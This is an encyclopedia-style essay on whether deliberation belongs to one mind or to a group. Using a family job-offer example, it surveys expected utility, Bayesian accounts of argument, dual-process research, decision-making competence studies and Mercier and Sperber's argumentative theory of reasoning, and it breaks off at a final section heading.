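# Is Reasoned Decision-Making Individual or Social? Accounts of Deliberation, Emotion and Large Choices

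## What the dispute is about

Reasoned decision-making means settling what to do by weighing reasons for and against the options. Philosophers have written about it since Aristotle, and psychologists have run many experiments on reasoning since the 1960s. Most have treated it as the work of a single mind. In *The Function of Reason* (2017), the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber remarks that the standard image of reasoning is Rodin's Thinker, alone with his ideas. Sperber and others hold instead that reasoning is basically a social ability, and some philosophers go further and hold that groups themselves can reason. A related dispute is about whether feelings guide a decision or merely disturb it, and whether the answer depends on how much is at stake.

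Suppose a firm in another city offers a better job to a woman who lives with her partner and their teenage child. Her partner would have to look for new work, and the child has two years of school left.

Suppose she thinks it over on a long walk and decides to accept. The reasoning seems to be hers. Now suppose she argues it out with her partner at the kitchen table. She says that the schools are better there. Her partner answers that changing schools so close to the final exams could harm the child more than a better school would help. She had not thought of that, and she drops the point. Perhaps she did the reasoning and her partner supplied a fact. Or perhaps they did a single piece of reasoning together, since neither would have reached that conclusion alone. Now suppose all three vote without any discussion, and staying wins by two to one. The family has made a decision, but it is hard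 to identify anyone who reasoned to it on the family's behalf. The result would be the same even if one of them had voted on a whim.

### Inference, reasoning and deliberation

*Inference* is the broadest of the terms. Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), describe it as producing new mental representations, including beliefs and plans, from ones already held. It need not be conscious. The woman makes an inference when she hears her partner's voice go flat and gathers that the partner dislikes the idea. *Reasoning* is inference in which the thinker also considers reasons for the conclusion. She would be reasoning if she recalled that her partner turned down a transfer three years ago, checked whether the reasons for that refusal still applied, and concluded from this that the partner would probably refuse again.

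*Deliberation* is weighing reasons before deciding. It can be private, as on the walk, or joint, as at the kitchen table. *Practical reasoning* is reasoning about what to do, such as whether to move to the new city, rather than about what to believe, such as whether the schools there are good.

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that people deliberate about things they can bring about by their own efforts and whose outcome is unclear, such as medical treatment or making money, but not about things like the solstices. He also holds that people deliberate about means and take the end for granted. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. On this view, choice always involves both desire and reasoning. Aristotle adds that on important questions "we call in others to aid us in deliberation", because we do not trust ourselves to decide alone. Everyone in the modern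 dispute could accept that remark, since it leaves open whether the helpers reason together with the person they help or only bring material for that person to reason about.

Some definitions settle the dispute before any evidence is considered. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports a common one, on which reasoning is a "private mental act". On that definition, the argument at the kitchen table consists of two sets of private acts with some talk in between, so it cannot itself be reasoning, and no experiment could show otherwise. The vocabulary has a similar bias. The philosopher of logic Catarina Dutilh Novaes notes in *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction* that "inference" usually suggests one agent's mental act, while "argument" often brings several agents to mind. It is better to define reasoning by the presence of reasons, and to leave open whether they are silent or spoken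 and whether the thinker has to be one person.

### Place, function and assessment

People who call reasoning "social" may be answering any of three questions, and much of the literature conflates them. The question of place is whether reasoning happens inside one person's head or across several people and any notes and spreadsheets they share. The question of function is what the capacity to reason is for. The question of assessment is whether someone who calls a decision rational or foolish is judging a person's conclusion or a group's.

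Mercier and Sperber use "function" in its biological sense, to mean an effect of a trait that explains why the trait evolved and persisted. They compare reasoning to the human foot. People can both run and walk on it, but its flat stance suits walking better, which is strong evidence that walking is its main function. A claim of this kind is about where a capacity came from and doesn't tell people how to use it, just as the foot's main function doesn't rule out running marathons.

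The answers can differ. Mercier and Sperber place the mechanism of reasoning in individual minds but think its function is social, namely the exchange of arguments. The reverse is just as coherent. Suppose the woman and her partner fill in a list of pros and cons together, one estimating costs and the other doing the sums. The process is then spread across two people and a sheet of paper, but its whole purpose may still be to help her reach a sound decision of her own.

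The same decision can also be judged differently as an individual's and as a family's. Suppose the other two tell her to decide for all of them, and she thinks it through alone and accepts the job, which suits her but leaves them much worse off. Her choice may make sense as her own decision but be a poor one as the family's. Many philosophers dislike talk of a family deciding anything. Levi (1982), in *Conflict and Social Agency*, noted this widespread reluctance to count groups as agents. He also noted that neoclassical economists have little sympathy for group minds, yet their theory of consumer demand often treats a family as one consumer.

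The three should be kept apart because evidence on one does not carry over to the next. If pairs solve a problem more often than individuals do, the reason could be that reasoning evolved for argument, or that two people know more than one. Mercier and Sperber accept that a claim about function needs more evidence than this, and they ask for "signature effects", meaning features of how reasoning works that the proposed function would produce. They also grant that reasoning sometimes corrects a lone thinker's mistakes, whatever it evolved for. So even a firm answer about function would not settle whether the woman should take the walk or sit down at the table.

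### Trivial and substantial choices

How a person should decide may also depend on the kind of choice. A *trivial choice* is one where the person loses little whichever option they take. A *substantial choice* has large, lasting and hard-to-reverse effects, as with a career, a marriage or a serious medical treatment.

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser drew a related distinction in "Picking and Choosing" (1977). Choosing, in the definition the legal scholar Sunstein quotes in *Cass Sunstein: Picking vs. Choosing*, means taking an option because of differences in one's preferences. Picking means taking one when the preferences are symmetrical and no reason favours either option. Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, describes the three kinds of case in which the 1977 paper defends picking as rational: a shopper takes one of several identical cans of pickles,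 a contestant picks between two doors that look the same, one of which hides a treasure, and a traveller who could compare hotels in detail takes one without doing so, to save time and effort.

Picking can occur in important choices as well as trivial ones. In the case of the two doors, a fortune depends on the outcome, but there is still nothing to choose by. Ullmann-Margalit (1985), in *Opting*, says that "small" decisions in her sense are those with evenly balanced reasons, whatever their importance. Some trivial choices also don't involve picking, as when someone who prefers tea to coffee orders tea. Picking also differs from following a feeling. Stone, in *The Concept of Picking*, distinguishes it from acting on a hunch and from acting on brute desire. A person who is truly indifferent between two cans has no feeling to consult, so anyone who proposes to leave trivial choices to feelings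 has to specify which ones they mean.

At the far end of the scale are what Ullmann-Margalit (2006), in *Big Decisions*, treated as a limit of decision theory, the mathematical theory of choice by probabilities and values. She compared it to Newtonian physics, which holds for middle-sized objects and fails for the very small and the very large. The central kind of big decision, which she called opting, has four marks:

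- It transforms the person. The 1985 essay makes this more exact: there is a sharp break in beliefs and values, beyond the slow drift that all choices add to.
- It is irrevocable, in that going back is either impossible or prohibitively costly.
- The person makes it in full awareness, believing that the alternatives are real and that the step is both transforming and final.
- The rejected option casts a "lingering shadow". It stays on as a yardstick by which the person measures the life they did choose.

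Opting differs from converting and drifting because a person who opts is aware of making a choice. A convert feels that there is no alternative. A person who drifts takes one small step after another and sees only afterwards that together the steps settled a career or a marriage.

The job offer is a substantial choice, but whether it is also a case of opting depends on the details. Moving to another city need not transform anyone's values, and Hechtlinger, Leuker and Hertwig, in *The transformative potential of decisions*, sensibly treat the power to transform as a matter of degree. If a move would transform the person, they may later judge the result by different values from those they held when they decided. Philosophers now discuss this difficulty under the heading of transformative experience.

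People can also make a large choice less irrevocable. Ullmann-Margalit's example in 1985 was the offer of an academic chair in an unfamiliar country. She advised teaching there for a term, then perhaps bringing the family for a year, and only then deciding. But the trial year would be reversible mainly for the woman. She might get her old job back, but the child could not get back a year at the old school. The same choice can be a revisable experiment for one member of a family and close to final for another. The 1985 account covers personal decisions and sets aside those that people take in an official role and that mainly affect others. The job offer is awkward for this account because it is a personal decision that changes three people's lives.

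The size of a decision is also distinct from its difficulty. Ullmann-Margalit (2007), in *Difficult Choices*, held that difficult choices typically combine weighty consequences with a clash of values, so a marriage can be a very large decision and an easy one. When values do clash, feelings tend to arise during the calculation. A note in *Big Decisions* repeats a story about Phoebe Ellsworth, who was considering a post at another university and drew up a balance sheet of pluses and minuses. Halfway through, she said, "Oh, hell, it's not coming out right!" and looked for more pluses to put on the other side. Her preference may have corrupted her reasoning, or it may have reflected more information than the sheet did. The anecdote fits both readings, and the dispute over emotion is largely about how to tell such cases apart.

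### From discourse to the solitary thinker and back

Aristotle defined a deduction as "speech (*logos*)" in which, once certain things are supposed, something different follows of necessity (translation from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Logic*). The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science takes this definition as a sign that Western thinkers largely treated reasoning and argumentation as the same thing until the modern era. The wording alone is weak evidence, because *logos* can also mean an account or a reason. The historical setting is stronger evidence. Dutilh Novaes's history of deduction, as *Deduction as a dialogical device* summarises it in a review, starts from Greek mathematics, dialectic (debate by question and answer) and the public debates of Athens, and continues through Aristotle to the medieval schools. Mercier and Sperber, by contrast, trace the view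 that reasoning exists to improve the individual's thinking back to Descartes and the ancient Greeks. The two histories conflict less than they seem to, because one is about how people practised reasoning and the other is about what they thought it was for.

In *A Discourse on Method*, Descartes describes reasoning alone. Winter had stopped him in Germany on his way back to the army, and he spent a day by himself in a heated room, thinking. One of his first thoughts was that works made by many people, such as buildings, tend to be less perfect than those made by one. Reason, he wrote, is "to be found complete in each individual". The Swiss child psychologist Jean Piaget emphasized other people's role instead. In *Judgment and Reasoning in the Child*, Piaget (1928) asked what makes anyone want to check a belief, and answered that it is the shock of meeting other people's thought. He wrote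 that "proof is the outcome of argument" and that logical reasoning is "an argument which we have with ourselves", and gave the psychologist Pierre Janet much of the credit for the idea. Strictly, this is a claim about the origins of reasoning, so it allows that an adult may reason entirely alone, using a skill that could only have been learned with others. The idea influenced research on child development, but until very recently experimental research on reasoning treated it as individual, as Descartes had. According to the Open Encyclopedia, so did Piaget's later work.

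### The positions

On the *individualist account*, reasoning is a capacity of one mind, and other people supply it with information. The partner's remark about exams is then evidence, like a school's published results. On Mercier and Sperber's *interactionist account*, reasoning evolved for giving and judging reasons among people, so discussion at the kitchen table is its primary use and thinking alone on a walk is a secondary one. On the *distributed account*, a group with its tools and procedures carries out some reasoning as one system, so the reasoner may be the couple together with their list.

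Those who call reasoning social also disagree about what the exchange of reasons is for. Dutilh Novaes (2025) begins *The Social Epistemology of Reasoning and Argumentation* with the accounts of John Stuart Mill and Alvin Goldman, which she thinks rest on idealised assumptions that limit their use in real life. She contrasts them with Mercier and Sperber's account and with Michael Tomasello's, which emphasises coordination. Neither of these makes truth the ultimate goal. Her own proposal treats argument as a form of social exchange. Theories of emotion can fit individual or social accounts of reasoning, because a feeling could guide a lone thinker or a whole family. One popular view leaves trivial choices to feelings and substantial ones to reason.

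Experiments can test some of the disagreements, such as whether a group that talks reaches better answers than the same people would by *aggregation*, the combining of separate judgements by a rule such as a vote. They can also test whether a person thinking alone goes through anything like an exchange of objections, and whether feelings carry information that a list of reasons leaves out. Whether a group can hold a conclusion as its own is partly a matter of logic. Who should have a say in the job offer is a separate question, because skill at reasoning is not the only thing that entitles a person to take part, and the teenager may have a strong claim to be heard even if they argue badly.

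## Reasoning as the work of one mind

Individualists accept that people usually talk before they make a large decision, but they argue that talk alone can't settle it. A woman who has discussed a job offer with others still has to judge what is likely to happen and how much it would matter to her, and then draw a conclusion from the two. The most exact theory of how to do this, *expected utility*, is a theory of one person's choice.

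### The job offer as a calculation

A utility is a number that represents how much a person values an outcome. To find the expected utility of an option, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility.

Suppose staying is worth 60 to her, and she knows what staying would be like. Moving is worth 90 if it goes well and 20 if it doesn't, and she puts the chance of its going well at 0.6. Then moving scores

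(0.6 × 90) + (0.4 × 20) = 54 + 8 = 62

which is slightly more than 60, so she should go. She can also work out how likely success would have to be for the options to come out equal. If that chance is *p*, then 90*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 60, so 70*p* = 40 and *p* is about 0.57.

The break-even figure is probably more useful to her than the score. If the chance of success were 0.56 instead of 0.6, moving would score 59.2 and she should stay. Nobody can forecast a family's life in a new city to within four percentage points, but she may be able to find out whether the chance is nearer to 0.4 or 0.8, and the calculation shows that this is worth finding out.

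To do the calculation, she needs a list of options, the ways each could turn out, and a probability and a utility for each outcome. Much of this comes from other people. The recruiter tells her about the firm, and friends who made the same move tell her how long it took to settle in. She still has to decide how much to trust them.

The utilities are harder to obtain. Their absolute size doesn't matter. If she doubled every number and added ten, staying would score 130 and moving 134, and the break-even chance would still be 0.57. Only the position of staying between the bad move and the good one matters. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave the theory its modern form in the 1940s, measured this with gambles. She asks herself what chance of a good move would make her just willing to give up staying. If her answer is 0.57, staying belongs at 60 on a scale where the other outcomes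 are 20 and 90. But this method requires her to supply the break-even chance herself, so she can't use the arithmetic to decide how much risk to accept, only to stay consistent with what she has already decided about risk.

The theory is about consistency. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions will choose as if maximising expected utility. One condition is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The conditions all apply to a single chooser's preferences. If the woman cares about her partner and child, their happiness is already part of her 60, 90 and 20. But if her partner would put staying at 80, she considers that number only as a fact about someone she loves. An individualist will think this is right, since it is her decision whether to accept the job.

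### Another person's argument as evidence

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford gave arguments a place in this calculation in *The Rationality of Informal Argumentation* (2007) by applying Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to everyday arguments. In their model, hearing an argument is like seeing a test result. Its strength depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the hearer would be to meet this evidence if the conclusion were true than if it were false. The hearer multiplies their earlier odds for the conclusion by this ratio to get the new odds.

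Suppose the woman starts with a prior probability of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1, that changing schools now would damage her child's exam results. Her partner then tells her that several pupils who left the school at this stage fell badly behind. She judges that she would be three times as likely to hear this if such moves do harm as if they don't. Her odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75.

She can now use the new figure in her decision. Suppose she gave the move a 0.8 chance of going well if the change of school does no harm, and 0.4 if it does. With even odds of harm, these average to the 0.6 she started with. Now the average is (0.25 × 0.8) + (0.75 × 0.4) = 0.5, so moving scores only 55 and she should stay. Her partner has changed her mind, and she did all the reasoning in her own head.

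The model also explains why some arguments deserve more weight than others that use the same words. If the teenager repeats the story about the pupils after hearing it from the partner, the woman learns almost nothing, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. If a teacher who doesn't know about the conversation offers independent evidence that is just as strong, the odds become 9 to 1 and the probability 0.9.

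The model works best when the speaker knows something the hearer doesn't, but often an argument contains no new information. The woman may already have known that the exams were two years off and that new schools unsettle children, but not have put the two together until her partner did. An ideal Bayesian reasoner has already drawn every consequence of what they know, so this kind of argument should not change their probabilities. An individualist can fairly answer that real people are not ideal and sometimes need a prompt. But a prompt that joins two of the woman's own beliefs looks more like a step in the reasoning than like information supplied to it.

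### Fast and slow thinking

Few people do sums like these when they decide, so an individualist also needs an account of how people actually think. For several decades the most popular one has been *dual-process theory*, which divides thinking into a fast, effortless kind (intuition, or "System 1") and a slow, effortful kind ("System 2"). The standard illustration is a puzzle from the psychologist Shane Frederick. Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, and the bat is a dollar more expensive than the ball. What is the price of the ball? Most people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05.

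On the traditional version of the theory, people's intuitive answer is 10 cents, and they get the right answer only if they check it, so each person has to criticise their own thinking. There was decent evidence for this. People who answered such problems correctly tended to take longer and to score higher on tests of cognitive ability, and people did worse when experimenters hurried them or gave them something to memorise at the same time.

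De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, argues that the traditional account of fast and slow thinking credits slow thought with too much. In one of the largest studies he reviews, limiting deliberation cut accuracy on a range of classic problems only from 62% to 52%. If the right answers had depended on slow thought, accuracy should have fallen much further. He relies most on experiments in which people answer each problem twice, first under a tight deadline while doing a memory task, then again with as much time as they want. Those who are right the second time were often right the first time too.

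He also finds a logical flaw in the usual account of what triggers slow thought. Slow thought takes effort, so people need some way to determine when to start it. The usual proposal was that System 2 steps in when its answer conflicts with that of System 1. But if only System 2 can produce the correct answer, it must already have done so before any conflict can be detected. This problem can be avoided if intuition can produce both answers. *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* (Kosourikhina and Handley, 2025) describes a model in which a problem can prompt several quick responses of different strengths. When one is much stronger, the person gives it and moves on. When two are closely matched, the person may sense a conflict and stop to think.

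People seem to sense when a stereotype conflicts with the numbers. In *Biased but in Doubt*, De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (2011) told students that a psychologist had drawn one person at random from a sample of 995 women and 5 men. The person, Jo, was finishing an engineering degree and liked loud music and beer. Many people say that Jo is probably a man, although the numbers make a woman more likely. In other versions of such problems, the numbers and the stereotype supported the same answer. Students who followed the stereotype against the numbers were less confident in those answers than in their answers to the versions without a conflict. In earlier studies, people who thought aloud while solving such problems hardly ever mentioned the numbers, so they may be unable to put this doubt into words. Thirteen-year-olds didn't show it, which suggests that it develops with age.

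A doubt is useful only if the person acts on it, and the evidence that people do is less encouraging. In *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, Raoelison and De Neys (2019) gave 62 people 50 variants of the bat-and-ball problem, asking for a hunch and then a final answer to each, without feedback. In one variant, a building has 340 dogs and cats, with 300 more dogs than cats, and the question is how many cats there are (20, though 40 springs to mind). Thirty-eight people were mostly wrong throughout, in both their hunches and their final answers. Another ten began with wrong answers but understood the problem before reaching the twentieth variant. The remaining fourteen gave a correct final answer to the first variant, but only five of them had the correct hunch.

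Once the people who saw the point had corrected themselves once or twice by deliberation, they usually got the following problems right on their first hunch. So some of the correct intuitions in two-answer experiments may come from slow thinking a few minutes earlier. If so, deliberation has a bigger role than its small effect on any single answer suggests, because it can train later intuitions.

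Most people, however, find the wrong answer very hard to give up. *The formation and revision of intuitions* (Meyer and Frederick, 2023) reports 59 studies with 72,310 participants, mostly on the bat and ball problem. The mistaken intuition often survived whatever further reflection the researchers could induce, and many people kept to it even when shown simple arithmetic that contradicted it.

### Whether the intuitions are logical

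Some psychologists doubt that intuition is sensitive to logic at all. An early claim that it is sensitive rested on the finding that people like the conclusions of valid arguments better than those of invalid ones, even when nobody asks them about validity. Singmann, Klauer and Kellen (2014), in *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, got the same result with the original materials. But in those materials each conclusion, such as "some ice creams are not hot", appeared only with a valid argument or only with an invalid one, so people might have liked some of the sentences better regardless of validity. When they assigned conclusions to valid and invalid arguments at random, the effect disappeared.

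A newer suspicion is that people respond to repeated words rather than to logic. For example, the argument "If the tumour disappears, then the cancer is cured; the cancer is cured; so the tumour disappeared" is invalid, since something else might have cured the cancer, but its conclusion repeats the terms of the premises just as a valid argument's would. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* (Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which such matching swayed people's judgements of whether a conclusion was believable, in invalid arguments as well as valid ones. Sensitivity to logic should have had an effect only where validity differed.

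This complicates the evidence from felt conflict. Kosourikhina and Handley give the example "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore, roses are flowers." Experimenters class this as a conflict problem because the conclusion is believable but the argument is invalid. But there is no conflict for someone who intuitively thinks the conclusion follows. On invalid arguments of this general type, people are often faster or more confident on the supposed conflict problems than on the others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they had logical intuitions. However, *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm*, also recent, supports logical intuitions with problems like the one about Jo.

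The matching explanation seems strong for formal arguments but weaker for the cats and dogs problem, where the wording suggests 40 and some people still answer 20 within five seconds. Which explanation is right may not matter much for the individualist account, because a person can have the quick doubt alone whether it comes from logic or from a rough cue that usually agrees with logic. The larger worry is that many people have the doubt and still give the wrong answer.

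### Skill at deciding

If reasoning is a capacity of individuals, some individuals should be better at it than others, and their advantage should last. In *Decision-Making Competence*, Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2020) review two decades of research on such differences. Their test has six parts, most of which measure how well a person follows rules derived from theories of rational choice such as expected utility. In one item, you have paid $100 towards a $200 ring when the shop across the street offers the same ring for $90. You should buy the $90 ring, because you can't get the first $100 back and finishing the payments would cost another $100. Other parts test whether people judge an option the same way when it is described as having a 75% success rate or a 25% failure rate, and whether their confidence matches their knowledge.

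*Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence* (Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff, 2015) examines, item by item, data the same researchers had collected earlier from 360 people from Pittsburgh, aged 18 to 88. Participants took the adult test and reported which of 41 bad outcomes, from sunburn blisters to bankruptcy, they had experienced, mostly over the previous ten years. People who scored in the lower half had experienced 32.3% of the outcomes that were possible for them, compared with 24.8% for people in the upper half. Some differences were much larger. Landlords had evicted 23.6% of the lower group before the lease ended, compared with 3.4% of the upper group. A few outcomes were more common in the upper group, including having over $5,000 of credit card debt.

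Overall, the link is real but modest. People who scored one standard deviation higher on the test had, on average, about a quarter of a standard deviation fewer bad outcomes (standardised coefficient −0.26). Test scores accounted for roughly 7% of the variation in outcomes between people. Controlling for age and socio-economic status reduced the coefficient to −0.15. Poorer people scored lower on the test, but they also face harder choices and have less to fall back on when one goes wrong, so it is difficult to separate the effects of bad decisions from those of bad circumstances. Most of the outcomes had also happened before anyone took the test, which leaves open whether poor skill caused them. Still, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues note that in the original analysis the link remained after controlling for both intelligence and social position.

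Other samples have given weaker results. *Decision-Making Competence, Social Orientation, Time Style, and Perceived Stress* found that scores did not help explain bad decision outcomes in two groups of professionals. Perhaps professionals differ too little in skill or circumstances for a modest link to show.

The best evidence that the skill lasts is an 11-year study. In *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence*, Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018) compared the scores of 146 people who took a youth version of the test at 19 and the adult version at 30. The two scores correlated at 0.50, and at 0.33 after the researchers allowed for cognitive ability, which is quite stable for two different tests taken so far apart. But most of the separate parts were much less stable than the whole. Consistency in judging risks correlated at only 0.07 across the years, although skill at applying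 a stated rule for choosing between products correlated at 0.55.

More recent research has focused on later life. *Measures of decision-making ability and functional outcomes in older adults*, a 2025 review, links possible decline with weaker reasoning and less consistent choices. In the Pittsburgh data, older people did worse at applying rules but better at ignoring sunk costs. *Everyday decision-making in later life* (2026) cites a finding that analytic decision-making declined more slowly in people with a greater sense of purpose.

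So something about a person makes them decide better or worse, and it lasts from one decade to the next. They may still owe this skill to others even if they use it alone, as with Piaget's claim about argument. One of the six parts of the test asks people to estimate how many of their peers would approve of various kinds of bad behaviour, which would be hard without contact with other people. Young people from poorer neighbourhoods, or whose fathers had problems with drink or drugs, also tended to score lower.

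### Answering for a choice

The individualist has a different argument, based on responsibility. If the woman moves the family and it goes badly, her child can reasonably ask her why she did it. "Your other parent persuaded me" is not a full answer, because she could have remained unpersuaded. She also has to say what she took to be good reasons, which seems to require that she weighed them herself. Similarly, a medical team may discuss and agree on an operation, but a competent adult patient still has to consent, and the surgeon has to make sure the patient understands what they are agreeing to.

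The argument from responsibility is a good one for the view that each person should make up their own mind before acting, but it is weaker as an argument about where reasoning happens. People are responsible even for choices they make on impulse, so responsibility doesn't show that any reasoning took place. Two people who sign a mortgage together are jointly responsible for it. The reasons someone gives afterwards may also not be the ones that moved them. Responsibility determines who has to defend a decision, which bears more on how reasoning is assessed than on where it happens.

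### The objection from simple mistakes

Mercier and Sperber challenge individualists to explain why, if reasoning is for helping a person find the truth and decide well, people who reason alone do so badly on simple problems. Most fail Wason's four-card task, in which they choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. When Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active woman named Linda, about 85% of people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People who reason alone also find arguments mainly for what they already think, a tendency known as myside bias.

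Mascarenhas (2019), in *Review of Mercier and Sperber's The Enigma of Reason*, replies that much of this evidence concerns *first-order* inferences, which are intuitive conclusions about the world, rather than *higher-order* inferences, which are about reasons for conclusions. Tversky and Kahneman explained the Linda result by saying that people swap a question about probability for an easier one about how typical Linda is of each group. This happens automatically, before anyone looks for reasons, so their explanation can't be judged a failed theory of how people weigh reasons. The old idea that these quick inferences exist to help individuals judge and decide remains plausible, because a fast and roughly right answer is often what a person needs. It is also hard to see how judging by typicality would help anyone win arguments.

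The reply works better for some tasks than for others. Mascarenhas admits that he feels no immediate pull towards any answer in the four-card task, and that his own mistake seems to come as he deliberates. He suspects that quick matching and poor reasoning about reasons both contribute to it. Intuition alone also doesn't easily explain the stubbornness that Meyer and Frederick found, since some participants kept their answers even with the arithmetic in front of them.

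He also asks whether talking to friends changes the intuition that the answer is "ten cents" or only helps people to overrule it, and thinks it plausible that the intuition stays the same. Training studies suggest otherwise. In one that Ghasemi and colleagues summarise, a short explanation of how such problems work improved the answers people gave under time pressure and while distracted by a memory task. Since explanations come from other people, others can apparently change a person's intuitions as well as their considered views.

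Mascarenhas still accepts Mercier and Sperber's claim about higher-order inference. He thinks that the capacity to produce and judge reasons most plausibly exists for social interaction, and that only first-order inference exists for individual decisions. If reasoning means inference in which the thinker considers reasons, as it does here, then he defends a large body of research on the individual mind by conceding that most of it was not about reasoning. An individualist who wants to claim that reasoning itself serves individual decisions has to argue that errors are a poor guide to function. Eyes are for seeing even though many people are short-sighted, and a capacity for working out what to do could be just as imperfect. But myside bias, unlike short sight, consistently favours what a person already believes.

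## Reasoning as an exchange of arguments

Mercier and Sperber think the consistent direction of myside bias suggests that it serves a purpose. On their interactionist account, people reason mainly to convince others and to judge whether others should convince them. Someone who wants to convince a listener has little use for arguments against her own view.

### What counts as a reason

The woman with the job offer might look at her bank statement and feel uneasy about moving. She has made an inference, but she doesn't yet have a reason in Mercier and Sperber's sense. She has a reason when she represents one thing as supporting another, for instance when she thinks the move is risky because the family's savings would last only three months.

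They hold that even this kind of thinking rests on intuition. Nobody can back up every step with a further step, so at some point a person just sees that one claim supports another. Their example is Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". Most people find it convincing at once, although philosophers still argue about what makes it a good argument. On this view, reasoning is one more kind of intuition, about how well reasons support conclusions, rather than a separate slow system that supervises intuition. It seems all-purpose only because reasons can be about anything.

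Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, which move a person to act or believe something, from normative reasons, which support the conclusion. Dogramaci (2020), in *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, suggests that by "reasons" Mercier and Sperber mean "advertised" normative reasons. People present these as good support whether or not they are, and they may not be the person's real motives. If the woman wants to leave because she is tired of her boss, but tells her partner about the better pension, the pension is an advertised reason.

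### Why listeners are on their guard

Communication lasts only if both sides gain from it. If lying carried no penalty, listeners would do better to ignore what they heard, and speaking would then be pointless. Some animal signals avoid this problem because they are hard to fake. Only a strong stag, for example, can carry huge antlers. Words are easy to produce, and very few sentences prove themselves true, as "I am not mute" does when said aloud.

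Sperber, Clément and colleagues, in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), argue that humans therefore have mental mechanisms that guard against deliberate and accidental misinformation. Mercier and Sperber describe the two most important. People adjust how far they trust a speaker according to the speaker's competence and goodwill, and check whether what they hear fits what they already believe. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, adds that this vigilance is a large part of why speakers are honest.

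The guard also keeps out messages that are true and useful. Suppose the woman tells her partner, "You would find work there." Her partner doesn't think she is lying but gives her word little weight, because she wants to move and knows little about the partner's trade. She then points out that the partner's old manager now runs an office in that city and has twice asked whether the partner would come back. The partner already knew both facts but, reminded of them, finds it hard to go on believing that there would be no work.

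A speaker can use reasons to persuade a wary listener. She starts from things the listener already believes, or will take on trust, and shows that accepting the conclusion fits with them better than rejecting it. The listener can then check the argument instead of trusting her about the conclusion. So an argument can persuade without adding new information, which the Bayesian model has difficulty explaining.

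If arguments work this way, a good one should be equally convincing whether or not people trust its source. In *Replies to Critics*, Mercier and Sperber (2019) report an experiment that gave people equally strong arguments from highly trusted or highly distrusted sources. The source didn't seem to affect how people evaluated the arguments. Mercier and Sperber expect status to matter in other ways. People may work harder to understand an argument from someone they respect, and an employee may agree aloud with a boss's silly reason without thinking it is any good.

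### One-sided speakers and strict listeners

The theory predicts that people who produce arguments will be lazy as well as biased. In *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), Mercier gives the example of a couple, Sarah and Martin, choosing between a flat in Soho and one in Brooklyn. Martin says that his commute would be shorter from Brooklyn. Sarah could answer that hers would be longer, that she has had the worse commute for years, or that she would have to travel at rush hour. Preparing for all of these objections would take Martin more effort than offering a passable argument, seeing which objection she raises, and answering it, for example by saying that she only goes in twice a week.

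Listeners have different interests from speakers. If they accept bad arguments, they will be misled, and if they reject good ones, they will miss something useful. So they should be demanding but fair, even towards arguments against their own views.

Mercier and Sperber collect some older findings that fit the first half of this well. In 1980 Asher Koriat and colleagues asked people general-knowledge questions, then asked some of them for reasons supporting their answers. This didn't change their confidence, presumably because they had already been thinking of such reasons. People who had to give reasons against their answers became much less overconfident. People can evidently also look for disproof when they dislike a claim. Another study used the four-card task with a rule that stated a stereotype about a group. When the stereotype was negative, more than half of the group's own members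 chose the right cards to test it, compared with under 20% of everyone else.

It is harder to show that listeners judge arguments fairly. In 1979 Charles Lord and colleagues showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies of whether it deters crime, with almost identical methods and opposite results. People on each side thought the study that went against them was much worse. Mercier and Sperber reply that these people weren't evaluating the studies but producing arguments to defend an opinion they already had. They may be right, since later experiments found that people who spend extra time on an unwelcome argument spend most of it thinking up counterarguments. But if every unfair judgement counts as production, no experiment could find unfair evaluation. In their replies to critics, Mercier and Sperber accept that evidence of deep bias against opposing reasons would count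 against their theory, so they need a way to tell evaluation from production that doesn't depend on whether the result was fair.

Listeners can also miss a good argument without being biased. In one problem, a man buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it again for $90. He has made $20, but some people subtract $10 because he paid more to get the horse back. Laura Macchi and Maria Bagassi found that the correct sum did not convince people who made this mistake unless the explanation also dealt with what had misled them. Mercier and Sperber reply that the explanation came from an experimenter, whereas their prediction is about group discussion. This is reasonable, since in a discussion the listener could say, "But he lost ten dollars buying it back," and the speaker would know what to explain.

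Myside bias need not be a defect when listeners are strict, because it can save work by dividing the labour between speakers. *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), in a passage Dogramaci quotes, describes two engineers, Ella and Dick, building a bridge together. Ella favours a suspension bridge and Dick a cantilever. Each could list the pros and cons of both designs, which would make eight lists between them. Or Ella could list the pros of her design and the cons of his, while Dick did the reverse, which would make only four lists and leave nothing out. Each could then judge the other's case, which is easier than finding the arguments.

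This only works if the two disagree and both want a good bridge. If both favoured the suspension bridge, they would make the same one-sided case and neither would look for its faults. But people with a common cause can still disagree usefully. Mercier and Sperber mention twelve Quakers who campaigned against slavery in Britain. Because they agreed on the goal, they might have talked each other into demanding immediate emancipation, which was unrealistic at the time. They concentrated on ending the slave trade instead, possibly because they still disagreed about the best means.

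### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

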